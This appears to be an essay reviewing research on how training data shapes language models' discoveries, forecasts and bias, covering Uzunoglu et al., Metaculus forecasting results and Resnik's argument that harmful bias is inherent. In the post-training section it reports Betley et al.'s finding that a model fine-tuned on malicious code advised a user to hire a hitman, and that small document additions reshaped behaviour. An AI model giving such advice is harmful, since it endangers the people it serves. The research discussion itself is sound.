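Language models can help find results that were in no training text because nobody knew them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that leading models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Their own experiments examine which features of training data make discoveries more likely.

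Uzunoglu and colleagues start from Kalai and Vempala's result that facts seen once in training predict how often a calibrated model makes things up. Kalai and Vempala treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which gives a model almost no chance of discovering new facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If a model's guesses on the frontier are true with probability *g*, it makes *g*/(1 − *g*) discoveries for every false statement there, which is one at 50% and four at 80%.

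In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. They then asked the models to predict materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version, given the chemical elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal structure. A prediction counted as a success only if it gave the exact formula. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. Discoveries rose steadily with that share, both in this task and in a second one, predicting a single change to a DNA sequence.

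In a test on unseen materials from the same version of the database, gpt-oss-20b produced more discoveries and more hallucinations when a higher share of its training examples appeared only once. Greater variety in the training data didn't explain the pattern, because discoveries still rose when every training set contained the same number of distinct element sets. Training on the same examples three or five times eliminated the pattern and worsened the model's calibration.

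These results show that a model can do more than repeat its training text. They are weaker evidence about bias, because the new materials came from the same database as the old ones. If chemists neglect some kinds of material, the training and test data probably share that gap.

### Forecasts of events after training

Forecasting tests predictions against real events instead of more text. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI system won for the first time the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

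A separate series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten. Weak bots may explain that result, but it shows that adding forecasters doesn't guarantee their errors cancel.

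A model's training text cannot contain the outcome of a later event, so accurate forecasts need other things too, including evidence gathered at the time of the forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes the typical system as a leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Training still gives the model background knowledge and the ability to weigh the evidence it finds.

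The published results don't separate the model's contribution from that of the evidence it found through search. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and the differences in their scores were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the choice of search tool mattered little, but measuring how much the evidence contributed would require a bot without search.

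Another benchmark shows how strong the supplied evidence can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price, which already summarises many people's opinions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters had done worse on these questions than the market price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well on such questions by copying the price.

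Forecasting therefore shows that a model combined with current evidence can be much less biased than its training text alone would make it. This may not hold for every kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters answer other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

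### Resnik's argument that harmful bias is inherent

These successes concern accuracy. Resnik argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024, accepted by *Computational Linguistics* in 2025) that bias will remain as long as developers build models the way they do now.

Resnik first defines bias as a tendency to follow one's prior whatever the evidence. Let P(*o*) be the probability of an output ignoring the input, and P(*o* | *a*) its probability given input *a*. Bias is the inverse of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

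*B* = 1 / D(P(*o* | *a*) ‖ P(*o*))

If the input makes no difference, the divergence is zero and the bias is infinite. This meaning of "bias" is close to Tom Mitchell's, who used the word for a leaning, and such a bias can be harmless or useful.

For Resnik, harmful bias comes from using information that it would be wrong to use, such as an applicant's race. The formula compares the output for the full input with the output after removing that information, and again takes the inverse of the divergence. The inverse appears to be a slip. Suppose a model recommends hiring someone with probability 80% when the input includes the person's name and 50% when it doesn't. The divergence is 0.28 bits. If the name made no difference, the divergence would be zero, and the printed formula would give the fair model infinite harmful bias. Without the inverse, the formula measures what Resnik describes.

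The argument itself has four premises:

1. Training makes a language model match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible.
2. Prejudice is among the things that shape what people write, so a model that matches the text well will pick up its patterns.
3. Training on frequencies alone gives a model no way to separate harmful patterns from other patterns.
4. Later corrections cannot reliably remove the harmful patterns, because they are entangled with what makes the model useful.

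Three statements about nurses illustrate the third premise: nurses work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and they tend to wear dresses on formal occasions. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true at present and is harmless to use. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who assumed a woman was a nurse because she wore a dress would be stereotyping. All three appear in text simply as words that occur together.

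The third premise is the most doubtful, because text also records how people treat these statements. Writers discuss male nurses without seeing a contradiction, and they criticise people who assume that a woman in a hospital is a nurse. A model trained to predict such passages has some evidence of the distinction. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction but says this does not show that it governs the model's other predictions. Earlier experiments support that caution, since models often describe a distribution correctly and then fail to follow it.

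Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about fairness, not accuracy. The statement about dresses is true, so making the training text more accurate would not make the model's predictions fairer.

### The case against post-training as a cure

Resnik defends the fourth premise mainly by criticising training on human ratings. A small group of raters, following a developer's instructions, replaces the biases of millions of writers with its own. Ideas of what is offensive can change faster than developers release models. The penalty for drifting from the base model preserves harmful patterns along with useful ones. Developers also can't see clearly what a correction has changed inside the model.

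Resnik supports the last point with an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write malicious computer code. One of the models then advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The experiment shows that narrow training can have unpredictable effects on unrelated behaviour. It also suggests that later training can change a model's behaviour broadly, which leaves some hope that corrections could bring broad improvements.

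Early readers of the essay raised several objections. One asked for evidence of real harm, and Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies of it. Most research shows bias in laboratory tests, though Resnik argues that regulators would not wait for more evidence if the product were a drug. Another reader pointed out that people are biased too. Resnik replies that societies have long experience of anticipating human prejudice but little experience with models, and that developers could change how models are designed.

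Resnik also grants that the conclusion depends on how developers train models, including their use of huge, largely unselected collections of text. Tice and colleagues greatly changed a model's behavior by adding documents that made up 1% of its training text, which shows that this assumption matters.

Much of Resnik's case rests on research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) into prejudice against African American speech. When asked directly about African Americans, the models they tested gave favourable descriptions such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". But when the models made hypothetical decisions about people, African American dialect still triggered negative stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback hides models' racism but leaves it intact.

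"Conceal" may imply more than is needed to explain the evidence. Raters mostly correct the answers they see, and a question about a racial group is easier to recognise as sensitive than a sentence in dialect. Post-training could therefore fix answers to questions about the group without changing how the model responds to dialect. Either way, a test that only asks a model for its opinion of a group would miss the remaining bias.

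### Whether post-training removes a prior or covers it

Later researchers have looked inside models for priors that don't show in their answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small post-trained models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They recorded each model's internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and on sentences from beginners, and used the average difference to measure how expert the model represents a user to be.

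To check whether this measure affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. The smallest Gemma model recommended hiring 49.6% of job candidates normally, 74.6% after the addition and 24.8% after the subtraction. The researchers then had users mention their race, gender or income while asking a work question. These details changed the internal measure more than they changed the reading level of the answers, and the reading level hardly varied with race or gender.

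The hidden associations did not always follow familiar stereotypes. One Gemma model represented Black, Hispanic and low-income users as more expert than others. A caption in the paper also describes the differences by race and gender as not significant, without specifying the measure, so the evidence for those differences is weaker than the abstract suggests. More importantly, Fuentes and Mueller did not test the base models. Their results show that a model's answers can look neutral while its internal activity does not, but they do not show that post-training caused the mismatch.

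Other evidence suggests that priors often survive post-training. Claude 4 Sonnet could still give frequencies close to the text's for American states, and OLMo 3's stereotypes about jobs persisted. Neither result shows that a prior must survive, and Young and Matthews' study of pain treatment does not establish whether training removed the racial differences that older models had shown. Testing ambiguous cases on a base model and its post-trained version, and measuring the internal activity of both, would help to settle this.
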